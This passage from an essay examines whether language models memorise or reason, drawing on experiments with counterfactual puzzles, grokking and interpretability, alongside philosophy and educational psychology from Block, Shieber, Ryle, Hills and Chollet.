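Lewis and Mitchell's other experiments are harder to attribute to counting. They used grids of numbers with one cell missing, normally at the bottom right. When they moved the gap to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine cases. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed the accuracy of either GPT-4 or people. GPT-4 therefore seems to have depended more on the puzzle's usual layout than on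 the usual digits. But it had to answer without writing out any steps, so too little computation could still be part of the reason its accuracy fell.

The experiment with code shows that GPT-4 could often find and apply the rule in a strange alphabet. It lacked quick access to the order of the letters, which both it and people have memorised for the normal alphabet.

Results from the best newer models support Webb and colleagues' side. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the same kinds of puzzle to five models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.2% of those with steps of one place and 97.3% of those with steps of two. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 solved 90.5% and 85.3%. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 solved 58.7% and 29.5%, the latter well below the 51.5% that people scored in the earlier experiment. Reducing GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to low cut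 its score on the one-place puzzles to 89.3%.

The study used the shuffled alphabet that had been online since 2023, so it may have been in some models' training data. Webb and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 with code did equally well on a second, new alphabet. That check would be worth repeating with the newest models.

### Do people get worse too?

People's scores also fall when a task changes, though not always at the same points. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, people did significantly worse when the steps were two places instead of one. In Lewis and Mitchell's, people did well on the simplest puzzles when symbols replaced letters, but their accuracy dropped substantially when the puzzles had one more complication, such as a reversed order.

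Logic is a similar case. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, asked people whether conclusions followed from premises. People accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but 10% of those with unbelievable ones. A model that does worse when the premises contradict common sense is therefore making a kind of mistake that people also make.

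Wu and colleagues suggest, without having tested people, that humans might also do worse under a time limit but could adapt given enough time to think and revise. This is plausible for adding in base 9, which most people would do slowly and badly at first. Their suggestion is a hypothesis about competence, and a fair test would give people and models similar help.

Researchers have sometimes got this wrong by testing people and models under different conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at handling sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

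### Memorising puzzles while learning to solve them

A model can both recall and reason. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models on logic puzzles and found that the two abilities developed together.

The puzzles are about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights." If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false and Ben would be a knight. But then his statement would be true and Ann would also be a knight, which is a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ben instead says "One of us is a knight and the other is a knave," the same kind of reasoning shows that Ben is the knight and Ann the knave. Someone who had only memorised the first answer would get the second puzzle wrong.

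Xie and colleagues turned the idea into a memorisation score:

score = (puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after a small change) / all puzzles.

A model that solves 90 out of 100 puzzles, and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change, scores 0.3. Careless reasoning can also produce a high score. Someone who memorises nothing but has a 70% chance of solving each puzzle would solve both versions about 49% of the time and score 0.21. The score is most informative when researchers compare puzzles from the training data with new ones, because careless reasoning should affect both equally.

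The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, mostly on 1,000 puzzles at a time. The models' memorisation scores were generally higher on the training puzzles than on new ones, and reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight characters, so the models had clearly memorised many answers.

The models also got better at new puzzles. Training on puzzles with a given number of characters generally improved accuracy on puzzles with a different number. After training on 10,000 eight-character puzzles with final answers but no reasoning, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new ones. It had solved almost none before, and a random guess would be right one time in 256. There are about 10<sup>24</sup> such puzzles, so it can't have seen many of the test puzzles in training. As training continued, Llama's memorisation score rose, but the share of solved training puzzles that it failed after a small change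 went down.

Llama improved on new puzzles even when every answer in its training data was wrong, so reciting those answers could not have helped. Each wrong answer still identified some of the characters correctly, and the model apparently learned from those parts. GPT-4o mini did not improve when every answer was wrong, but it did when no more than half were wrong.

The trained models reasoned better about knights and knaves, but they still got almost every answer wrong when a puzzle stated that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Their association of knights with honesty seems to have been strong enough to override the instructions.

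Xie and colleagues then examined Llama's internal activity. After the model was trained on answers alone, they could use the activity in its middle layers to tell true statements about a puzzle from false ones almost perfectly, much better than before training. This suggests that the model had learned something about how the puzzles work. They also used the activity to predict whether Llama would still solve a given training puzzle after a small change. The predictions scored 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There is some internal difference between puzzles the model recalls and those it works out, but this test detected it only roughly.

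### Sums that people stop counting

Psychologists have long used response times to test whether people recall an answer or work it out. Someone who counts to reach an answer should take longer to add five than to add two, while the size of the number should matter much less for someone who recalls it.

In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988), Gordon Logan used arithmetic with letters, in which B + 3 = E because E comes three places after B. At first, adults took longer on problems with more steps, as one would expect if they were counting through the alphabet. After much practice on the same problems, the number of steps hardly affected how long they took.

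In Logan's theory, every encounter with a problem leaves a separate memory of its answer. When the problem comes up again, counting and all these memories race against each other, and the fastest determines the response. The more memories there are, the sooner the quickest one is likely to arrive, just as the lowest of twenty dice rolls is usually lower than the lowest of two. The theory predicts that the time *T* falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly with the number of practice trials *N*:

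*T* = *a* + *b* × *N*<sup>−*c*</sup>,

where *a* is the fastest time the person can reach, and *b* and *c* describe how much there is to gain and how fast.

Logan and Stuart Klapp later tested practised people on letters they had not worked with. The number of steps again affected how long people took to answer, so they had learned particular answers and had not simply become faster at counting. This is much the same test as changing a task for a language model.

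Most psychologists assumed that adults answer small sums such as 3 + 2 from memory. Pierre Barrouillet and Catherine Thevenot (2013) challenged this in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*. They timed adults on sums of numbers from 1 to 4 and found that each extra unit added about 20 milliseconds to their response time. They suggested that adults still step through the numbers, but so quickly that they believe they are remembering.

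Jamie Campbell and Leah Beech (2014) tested this idea in *No generalization of practice for nonzero simple addition*. If adults use one fast procedure for all small sums, practising some sums should speed up others. It did not, except for sums with a zero, where people can apply a rule. This is fairly good evidence for recall, though a procedure that is already as fast as it can be might not improve either. Psychologists still disagree, after decades of experiments, about how adults know the answers to small sums.

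### A network that replaces stored sums with a method

With a small network, researchers can also work out the calculation it performs. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described grokking, the delay between memorising and generalising. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues examined what happens during that delay.

They trained a small network to add numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 whenever the total reached 113 or more, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It learned from 30% of the possible pairs. When it had finished learning, it was treating each number as an angle on a circle and adding the angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face. For an input *a*, it represented cos(*ωa*) and sin(*ωa*), where *ω* is a multiple of 2π/113. It then combined the values for both inputs using a rule from school trigonometry:

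cos(*ω*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*ωa*) cos(*ωb*) − sin(*ωa*) sin(*ωb*).

For each possible answer *c*, the network in effect computed cos(*ω*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the correct answer. It did this for several values of *ω* and added the results, which made the correct answer stand out.

The researchers checked the explanation by removing parts of the calculation. The network failed when they removed the few frequencies the method uses, but it still worked when they removed everything else.

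They could then track the method during training. The network first memorised its examples, which took about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 or so, it gradually built the general method, but its answers to new sums remained poor, so a test on new sums would have suggested that it had learned only by rote. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, then removed the stored answers, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Millière and Rathkopf cite this as a case in which a sound method exists but something else overrides it.

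Some of the networks that Song and Ye trained generalised at once, without memorising first. With their largest sets of sums, based on 197 and 199 instead of 113, at least one of the ten runs at every network size they tried did not show the delay between memorising and generalising.

### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and their methods are less tidy. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the total was somewhere in the nineties, while another worked out the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95.

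The part for the last digit resembles an entry in an addition table, so the model was recalling something. But it had not stored 36 + 59 = 95 as a whole, and it also used the same entry in quite different texts, such as to predict a year in a citation. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. This did not match what the researchers had found inside it, so asking a model whether it remembered or calculated is not a reliable test.

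*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar mixture in other models. Many individual units followed simple rules of thumb, such as raising the probability of answers in a certain range or with a certain remainder when divided by a given number. No single rule was enough to solve a problem, but many together usually picked out the right answer.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that the important question about a method like this is whether it is general. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they note that a giant table of stored sums would not amount to competence at addition, because it could not handle a sum outside the table, whereas a general method would count even if no human used it. People may feel that the system's method isn't really addition because it isn't how they add. Millière and Rathkopf call the underlying assumption mechanistic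 chauvinism, which means treating any difference from the human method as a sign that a system lacks real competence.

By this standard, the mixture in language models falls somewhere in between. It handles many sums the model has never seen, but because it is a collection of rules of thumb, it may fail on longer numbers, where the school method still works. We can find out by testing longer numbers, but not by judging how closely the method resembles a person's.

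### Removing what a model uses to recite

Another approach is to remove the parts of a model that support recitation and see which skills get worse. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the company Goodfire did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

The researchers used a large sample of text to estimate how sharply a model's average error rises when its parameters change slightly in a given direction. Changing a direction that supports a widely used skill raises the average noticeably because many texts depend on it. A direction that supports one memorised passage may matter a great deal for that passage but hardly at all for others, so changing it has little effect on the average. The researchers removed the directions with the least average effect.

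This cut the share of memorised passages that a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model could recite from nearly 100% to about 3%. The model's scores on several tests of logical reasoning, such as working out whether a combination of true and false statements is true, were 95% to 106% of the original scores. Its ability to answer questions about a text in the prompt also changed little, but its ability to recall facts without a text declined more, especially for rare facts.

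The model kept only about 66% to 86% of its original performance on arithmetic and on recalling facts. In some word problems, it still set out the right steps but got the calculation wrong.

This could mean that the model had stored many of its sums, or that exact calculation depends on specialised mechanisms the model uses for few texts, which the method would remove along with the memorised passages. The researchers leave both possibilities open. Comparing common sums with rare ones of the same length would help distinguish them, because losing stored answers should mainly affect the common sums, while damage to a general procedure should affect both kinds.

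## Does having memorised something count against understanding it?

Memorising here means storing an answer or a sequence and reproducing it unchanged. Even if researchers could tell whether a system had recalled or worked out each answer, people would still disagree about what recall shows. Most philosophers who have considered the question think that a machine could in principle hold a sensible conversation from memory alone and understand none of it. Many teachers think that learning by heart helps students to understand. These views are compatible, because memory could be insufficient for understanding without hindering it.

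### A machine that has stored every conversation

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block considered an improved version that doesn't depend on how gullible the judge is. In this version, a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything someone might type. Block then described a machine that meets this condition by looking up its replies.

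People can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a large and clever team listing all the strings that form a conversation in which one side always responds sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. A machine then uses this list to converse with a judge. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

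The machine could keep this up for an hour whatever the judge typed, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block concludes that even knowing how a system would respond to every possible question can't settle whether it is intelligent, because how it produces its responses also matters. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but had quite different psychological mechanisms. He rules out only some ways of producing the right behaviour, such as searching a list. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that most philosophers agree with Block about the machine.

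Block also gives an example in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in the second game, plays the second grandmaster's reply against the first, and so on. The two games are identical, so Jones is certain to score one point out of two, which would be an excellent result for almost anyone.

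Jones hasn't memorised anything, but the moves are still no evidence of skill at chess, because they come from other people. Block makes the same complaint about the conversation machine, that its answers are borrowed. Memorised answers are often borrowed too, but a player who works out a new opening move at home and then learns it by heart hasn't borrowed it from anyone.

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that we can easily dismiss even a program that looks up its answers in a table. Programmers often make a program faster by replacing a calculation with a table of stored results. Suppose scientists had a working computer model of a human mind and applied such changes automatically until only a table remained. The table would be an optimised version of the model, and McDermott argues that anyone who credits the model with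 mental states should credit the table with them too.

In McDermott's version nobody thinks up the replies, which is a good reason not to base the case on the programmers' cleverness. His version is less convincing as a defence of the table, because many small changes can add up to a large one. A table that gives the same answers as a mind may no longer do any of the processing that made us call the original a mind.

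McDermott also points out that the table would have to include pauses. Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so if a machine answered both at the same speed, people could tell it apart from her. If the table stored her delays as well, psychologists could not use response times to detect whether the machine was calculating.

### How long could the machine talk?

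Block anticipates the objection that nobody could build the machine. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be conceivable, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition of intelligence.

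That seems right, but people who suspect an actual program of reciting are not discussing a definition. For them the size of the table matters a great deal, and Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, worked out how much. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of entries, so a table with *N* entries can cover only about log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. Shieber takes 10<sup>120</sup> bits as an upper bound on what the universe can store and generously raises it to 10<sup>200</sup>. This gives

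log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>200</sup> ≈ 664 bits.

English carries roughly five bits per word, so a memorising machine as large as the universe would run out of storage after about 130 words, which is less than a minute of speech.

A machine that size would also be far too slow, because signals from its distant parts could not arrive in time for a reply. Taking the speed of light into account, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowered the limit to about 27 seconds. For a more realistic machine, imagine a ball one mile in radius that stores a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre. It holds about 1.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> bits, and log<sub>2</sub> of that is 94. At 200 words a minute, speech carries 16.7 bits a second, so the machine lasts

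94 / 16.7 ≈ 5.6 seconds.

These figures assume that the table has to cover everything the judge might say. A system that gives sensible answers to unpredictable questions for several minutes can't be relying on a complete table. It could still combine a much smaller table with general-purpose tricks, as Block suggests. An early program by Joseph Weizenbaum briefly fooled people by picking out words like "father" and answering with stock phrases such as "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?"

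Similar reasoning applies to language models. *Representation in large language models* (2025) finds it highly implausible that they work as lookup tables in the cases it discusses. Giorgio Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, argues that Llama 3.1 70B must have extracted general patterns, because it is 30 to 100 times smaller than its training text. But a model of that size still has room for many whole novels, so we can infer little from its size about whether it has stored the answer to any particular question.

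### Perfect endgames and French Scrabble

When few pieces remain on a chessboard, a complete table is small enough to build, and programmers have built them for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. These tables are called tablebases. The program that builds one works backwards from checkmate, first marking every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this marking until no more positions can be marked as won or lost, and the remaining positions are draws.

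A computer playing from a tablebase looks up the position after each legal move and chooses one that keeps the best result. It never makes a mistake. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, and even grandmasters often can't see the purpose of the moves.

No programmer thought of these moves, so a tablebase doesn't just repeat somebody else's intelligence, as Block's machine does. People still don't say that it understands endgames. A better explanation is that each entry covers only its own position. If someone erased one, the entries for similar positions wouldn't supply the answer unless a program searched through them. If someone added an eighth piece, the table would have no entry for the new position, whereas a player who understands rook endings can usually cope with an extra pawn.

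A person can also win with memorised answers. Nigel Richards, a New Zealander who had already won the English-language world Scrabble championship three times, won the French-language title in 2015 without speaking French. He had reportedly spent about nine weeks memorising the words in the French Scrabble dictionary.

Besides memorising words, Richards had to judge which word to play, which letters to keep and which squares to leave open for his opponent, and he was the best in the world at this. He understood Scrabble very well, even though he hardly understood French. Scrabble players need to know which strings of letters are valid but not what the words mean, so the list he memorised gave him all the French he needed for the game, though he couldn't use it to hold a conversation. A claim that someone "memorised it and doesn't understand" therefore needs to specify what they don't understand.

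### Drill and training

Tablebases and Richards's word list show that memory can produce excellent results without some relevant kind of understanding. The argument from memorisation depends on the stronger claim that a person who has memorised something does not understand it.

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), describes two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem. One gives it by rote while thinking about cricket, and the other is thinking about what he is doing. An observer who hears only the answers can't tell the boys apart. Ryle thinks we should look at what else each boy can do instead of searching for a hidden mental event behind the second boy's answer.

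Ryle applies this to a soldier who hits the bull's eye. To find out whether it was luck, we check whether he can get near it again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and whether he can advise the soldier next to him. A drunkard at a chessboard may also find the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators call it luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he can't describe the threat his king was under.

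Ryle also distinguishes two ways of teaching. In drill, pupils repeat something until they do it automatically. Soldiers learn to put a rifle on their shoulder this way, and children learn the multiplication tables. Training includes plenty of drill but adds examples and criticism, so that pupils learn to judge and correct their own performance. In Ryle's words, "Drill dispenses with intelligence, training develops it." Trained pupils improve on their last performance instead of just repeating it, as they would after drill alone.

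Ryle can't mean that rote learning excludes skill, since training includes drill, and his account of a boy learning chess confirms this. The boy probably learns the rules by heart and recites them to himself during his first games. Later he follows them without thinking of them, and he may forget how to state them. We would not say that he knew how to play if he could only recite the rules, but reciting them was one of the ways he learned.

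Ryle's advice to look at what else a person can do is easier to defend than his contrast between habit and skill. Chess masters take in much of a position within seconds and with little apparent effort, and this automatic recognition is part of their skill. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, argues that Ryle's division depends on confusing different senses of acting automatically, and that it disappears once we distinguish them. A player who finds the right move without deliberating may still be able to adapt it to another position and notice when it has gone wrong.

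### Two players who know the same line

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook and seems to understand very little. In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Alison Hills set out what such a student lacks. According to Hills, someone who understands why something is true can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reason. They can also do this in similar but not identical cases.

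Suppose that two players have memorised this line of the Ruy Lopez:

1 e4 e5 2 Nf3 Nc6 3 Bb5 a6 4 Ba4 Nf6 5 0-0 Be7 6 Re1 b5 7 Bb3.

Two chess players play the same opening line as White, instantly and without mistakes. Then an opponent castles on move 6 instead of advancing the b-pawn. One player has no memorised reply and makes a normal developing move. The other takes the knight on c6 with the bishop and, after Black recaptures, wins the pawn on e5 with the knight.

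The player who wins the pawn can explain that Black usually advances the b-pawn to drive the bishop away before it can take the knight that defends e5. They can also explain that White can't win the pawn the same way on move 4 because Black's queen could go to d4, attack both White's knight and the pawn on e4, and regain the pawn. After move 6, White's rook defends e4, so the queen's attack achieves much less. If Black plays the d-pawn to d6 on move 6, this player leaves the e5-pawn alone because the d-pawn now protects it. These are the similar cases that Hills's account requires.

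Until the opponent left the line, the two players' moves didn't show which of them understood it. Both had memorised it equally well, so memorisation can't explain why one of them doesn't understand it, and it gives us no reason to think that the other does.

The deviation is not a perfect test either, because a player could memorise the reply to it or recite a memorised explanation. A tester would then have to try another deviation, preferably one the player is unlikely to have prepared. No single correct reply can rule out memory, but recall becomes a less plausible explanation as the player copes with more new cases, much as Ryle's soldier does when he hits the target again in a stronger wind.

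Some players may have only part of what Hills requires. Ryle mentions witty people who make good jokes but can't say how they do it, and a player might likewise punish every deviation from a line without being able to explain why the moves work. A network trained only on chess can't explain its moves either, because it is designed to output only a move or an evaluation. People who think that understanding requires explanations will deny that the network understands the line, even if it handles every similar case, but their objection would apply whether or not it had memorised the moves.

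How a person came to have these abilities also seems to matter less. Kunihisa Morita (2024) discusses arguments that knowledge and understanding differ in this respect. A belief that is true by luck doesn't usually count as knowledge, because how a person acquired it matters, but understanding gained by luck may still count as understanding. If so, a player who first learned the Ruy Lopez by rote and later became able to explain and adapt it understands it as well as one who worked it out from principles.

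### Memorising in order to understand

Research on students in China and Hong Kong suggests that this order of learning is common. In the 1980s and 1990s, many Western observers were puzzled that these students did so well in international comparisons, because they thought the students relied on rote learning. In interviews for a 1996 study by Ference Marton, Gloria Dall'Alba and Tse Lai Kun, Chinese teachers distinguished mechanical memorising from memorising with understanding, which could mean learning by heart something already understood or repeating a text to understand it better.

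Bo Dahlin and David Watkins later compared Chinese and German secondary school students in Hong Kong. The German students tended to use repetition to check that they had remembered something. The Chinese students more often said repetition could also deepen their understanding, because they might find new meaning in a text each time they went over it.

These were interview studies, so they show how people think they learn. They show that we can't assume a student who is reciting a text is trying only to recite it, but they don't show that memorising a text leads to better understanding than spending the same time discussing it. Memorising might still help, because a chess player who knows a famous game by heart can think about it on the bus and compare it with another game. A player who has to look up the moves will probably do this less often.

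Understanding can also help memory. John Basinger used the meaning of *Paradise Lost* to remember its wording. The psychologist Daniel Willingham goes further in a slogan quoted by the teaching blog teacherhead in *Can you know something and not understand it?* (2022): "Understanding is remembering in disguise." The post gives the example of a pupil who remembers the rules of trigonometry from the word SOHCAHTOA but can't say why they hold. It argues that the pupil needs more knowledge, of a kind that gives reasons and links ideas, rather than a special form of insight.

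This usefully corrects the idea that knowledge and understanding compete, but it leaves out whether a pupil can use the knowledge. A pupil could memorise the reasons as well and still not see that they apply to a triangle drawn upside down.

The Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki made a related distinction in 1986 between routine and adaptive experts. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately but have trouble when the task changes. Adaptive experts also know why a procedure works, so they can modify it or invent another. Hatano gave skilled abacus users as one example of routine experts. They calculate very fast, and many can do it by imagining the beads, but this practice teaches them little about why the procedure gives the right answer.

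Inagaki's study of young children who kept goldfish at home gives a small-scale example of adaptive expertise. The children had learned to care for one animal by repeating ordinary tasks such as feeding. When Inagaki asked them about a frog, which they had never kept, they often reasoned from the goldfish, saying for instance that a baby frog could not stay small because their goldfish had grown. Children without goldfish were less able to make such predictions.

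Hatano and Inagaki thought that people are more likely to become adaptive experts if their task varies, if mistakes don't have serious consequences, and if the people around them value understanding as well as speed. A player who repeats an opening against a computer that always answers with the same moves gets no variation. One who plays it against many opponents, and asks afterwards why their unusual replies failed, gets much more. Both players memorise the line, but what else they do probably decides whether they become adaptive experts.

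Strong chess players seem to combine memorised routine with adaptability. Players who specialise in certain openings do worse outside them, which suggests that some of their expertise is routine. But stronger players are less likely to let a familiar solution keep them from finding a better one, so a larger store of routines doesn't seem to make them less adaptable.

### The charge of a double standard

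If people can both memorise and understand, it seems unfair to treat memory as disqualifying only in machines. Gilestro, a neurobiologist, says that sceptics do this when a language model solves a problem and they call its earlier learning "contamination", though nobody discounts a mathematician's ability for having studied similar problems. Gilestro thinks they demand "a standard of pristine originality that no human thinker could meet". Bram van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, adds that we are more lenient towards failure in people, since we don't take their frequent reasoning errors as proof that they can't think.

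Gilestro compares the sceptics with Thomas Jefferson, who dismissed the poems of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman educated in a Boston household, as beneath criticism. Gilestro stresses that the moral situations are not comparable and intends the parallel to apply only to the reasoning. If critics have decided beforehand that someone can only imitate, they will count even the best work as imitation and treat that person's education as a reason for suspicion.

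Researchers normally use "contamination" to mean that the test questions or their answers were in the training data. We apply the same standard to people. A teacher who learns that a student saw the exam paper the night before will disregard the mark, but won't hold it against the student that they attended the course. Some sceptics probably do apply a double standard to models, by treating training on the subject as if it were the same as seeing the test questions beforehand.

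Gilestro also calls the contamination objection unfalsifiable, because a critic can always say that something similar was in the training data. That is true of critics who refuse to name a test, but others do name one. Researchers have tested models on altered rules, unpublished chess puzzles and positions they had removed from the training data. The results have sometimes favoured the models and sometimes the critics.

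There is a better reason for drawing different conclusions from the same score, which is that two systems may have met very different amounts of material. Suppose that 90% of players who understand a certain ending can solve a puzzle about it, against 10% of players who don't. If we start with even odds that a player understands the ending, a correct solution raises the probability to 90%. Now suppose that the player comes from a group that has probably seen the solution, so that 98% of those who understand the ending and 80% of those who don't get it right. The same correct solution raises the probability only to

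0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80) ≈ 55%.

A tester who trusts the first player's solution more than the second's is applying the same standard to both players, but the evidence about them differs. The same standard would apply if one of the players were a computer.

Machines have usually learned from far more examples than people have. Van Dijk notes that children receive far less language input than language models do. In chess, a person who studied 100 new positions every day for thirty years would see about 1.1 million, while the strongest network trained by Ruoss and colleagues learned from nearly 500 times as many. Other things being equal, a given test position is more likely to resemble one the network was trained on than one the person has studied. However, very few of the network's test puzzles were in its training data, so its greater exposure does not show that it recalled the solutions. The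 difference in exposure may be better evidence of how efficiently people and networks learn, which is a separate question from whether either understands what it has learned.

Exams test only a small sample of what a candidate is supposed to know. Examiners can rely on the sample because people who answer such questions correctly can usually do much else in the subject. A language model may have learned so differently that this no longer holds, so a pass may tell us less about its other abilities than it would about a person's. The same caution applies to failures. Early language models often miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", but Gilestro points out that they received the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as individual letters. The mistake is therefore weaker evidence of poor spelling in a model than it would be in a child.

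Exposure matters least when there is no published answer for the system to learn. Gilestro describes a 2026 project in which Feng and colleagues gave 700 open conjectures from a database of Paul Erdős's problems to a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. The agent solved five in ways that appeared new, and mathematicians confirmed that the solutions were correct. The researchers also checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it had retrieved a solution from the literature. They did not claim to have ruled this out, since a proof can sit unnoticed in an old paper, but a critic who says the model remembered these solutions now has to suggest a possible source.

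## Is intelligence a stock of skills or the ability to acquire new ones?

The AI researcher François Chollet holds that intelligence is not a skill, so a system could understand chess, arithmetic and a hundred other subjects without being intelligent. This is the strongest form of the complaint about memorisation, because a high score on a familiar task can't refute it. Chollet uses "memorisation" broadly, to cover storing solution methods as well as facts.

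### Buying skill with data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the test differs from the training. Skill is only the product of this process. An engineer who writes a program to solve one kind of IQ question has shown intelligence, but the program has none and will fail on a different kind of question.

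Developers can therefore increase a system's skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations with good responses and, in a new situation, uses the response to the most similar stored one. It generalises a little, because the match need not be exact. With enough examples it could play any video game well, but more examples would never help it with situations unlike those it has stored.

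Chess is Chollet's main historical example. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that playing it well required the whole range of rational thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, mostly by searching, and it could do nothing but play chess. People use general abilities to learn chess, but a machine can play it without them. Since nobody is born knowing the game, Chollet thinks we can safely infer that a strong human player is good at learning in general. We can't infer this about a program that acquired its skill in another way.

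The paper also gives a mathematical definition. Leaving out some weights and averages, a system that has learned a task to a given standard scores

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Each quantity is a fraction of the shortest program that does the task to that standard. Priors are the part of the program that the system effectively had before it started. Experience is the part that training supplied, counting only relevant information new to the system. Generalisation difficulty is the part still missing from the simplest program that handles the training examples.

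Suppose two learners reach the same standard in an endgame with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. One started with a tenth of the solution and received three tenths in training, so it scores 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The other started with half and received four tenths, so it scores 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67. If the simplest program that handles the training examples also handles the test, the difficulty is zero and so is the score, however well the system plays.

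No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so the formula clarifies the idea but can't measure real systems exactly. Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only valid one. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the intuitive notion reduces to it. An elderly mathematician may learn new subjects slowly and still understand a familiar one more deeply than anyone else, and most people would call that intelligence too.

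### Fetching a method or composing one

In 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged Chollet in the interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. One of Patel's examples was a school problem about a class of 30 students, in which a fifth are 12 years old, a third are 13, a tenth are 11, and the task is to find how many are some other age. The answer is 11 students. Language models already solved about 95% of such problems.

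Chollet replied that a model stores a bank of solution methods, fetches the right one, puts in the new numbers and runs it. He was willing to call this reasoning, but distinguished it from composing a new method on the spot from pieces of old ones, which he considered much harder. He said models were "very much limited to fetching".

Patel objected that people need years of drill in algebra and geometry before they can do mathematics. Chollet agreed, saying that "in order to do effective reasoning, you need memory". He added that school is mostly memorisation, that someone adding two numbers is running a memorised program, and that even mathematicians rely on the shape of proofs they have seen. But he insisted that people can also adapt to situations they have no stored method for.

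He also said that chess at the highest level "is all about memorization". That is an exaggeration, since specialists play far better than club players even outside their own openings.

After these concessions, Patel and Chollet still disagree about whether a growing stock of methods can turn into an ability to compose new ones. Patel thinks it can, gradually, because a model with limited space does better to store one general method than many specialised ones. Larger models trained on more tasks should therefore learn increasingly general methods. Chollet agreed that limited space makes models reuse pieces of methods and generalise to some extent, but he argued that no number of skills adds up to general intelligence, because there are infinitely many possible tasks and the world keeps changing.

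Patel mentioned that Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers after receiving a dictionary and a grammar book. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. The same explanation could be given for any task a model succeeds at.

Chollet was more convincing when he named tests that models should fail. One was a shift cipher with an uncommon shift, such as nine places. Three months later, o1 could largely handle such ciphers. The other was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles he had designed.

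### Eleven thousand hours and ten million games

In a 2007 study of Argentinian chess players by Gobet and Campitelli, those who became masters had practised for about 11,000 hours on average when they reached that level. The fastest needed about 3,000 hours and the slowest more than 23,000. This range is a problem for Chollet's inference from chess skill to intelligence, because by his definition the master's title alone is much weaker evidence of intelligence than the title and the hours together.

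Someone who spent all 11,000 hours playing through games at ten minutes each would see 66,000 games. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from 10 million games, about 150 times as many, and was given an engine's score for every legal move. A human player usually gets much less feedback, such as the result of the game and a few comments from a coach.

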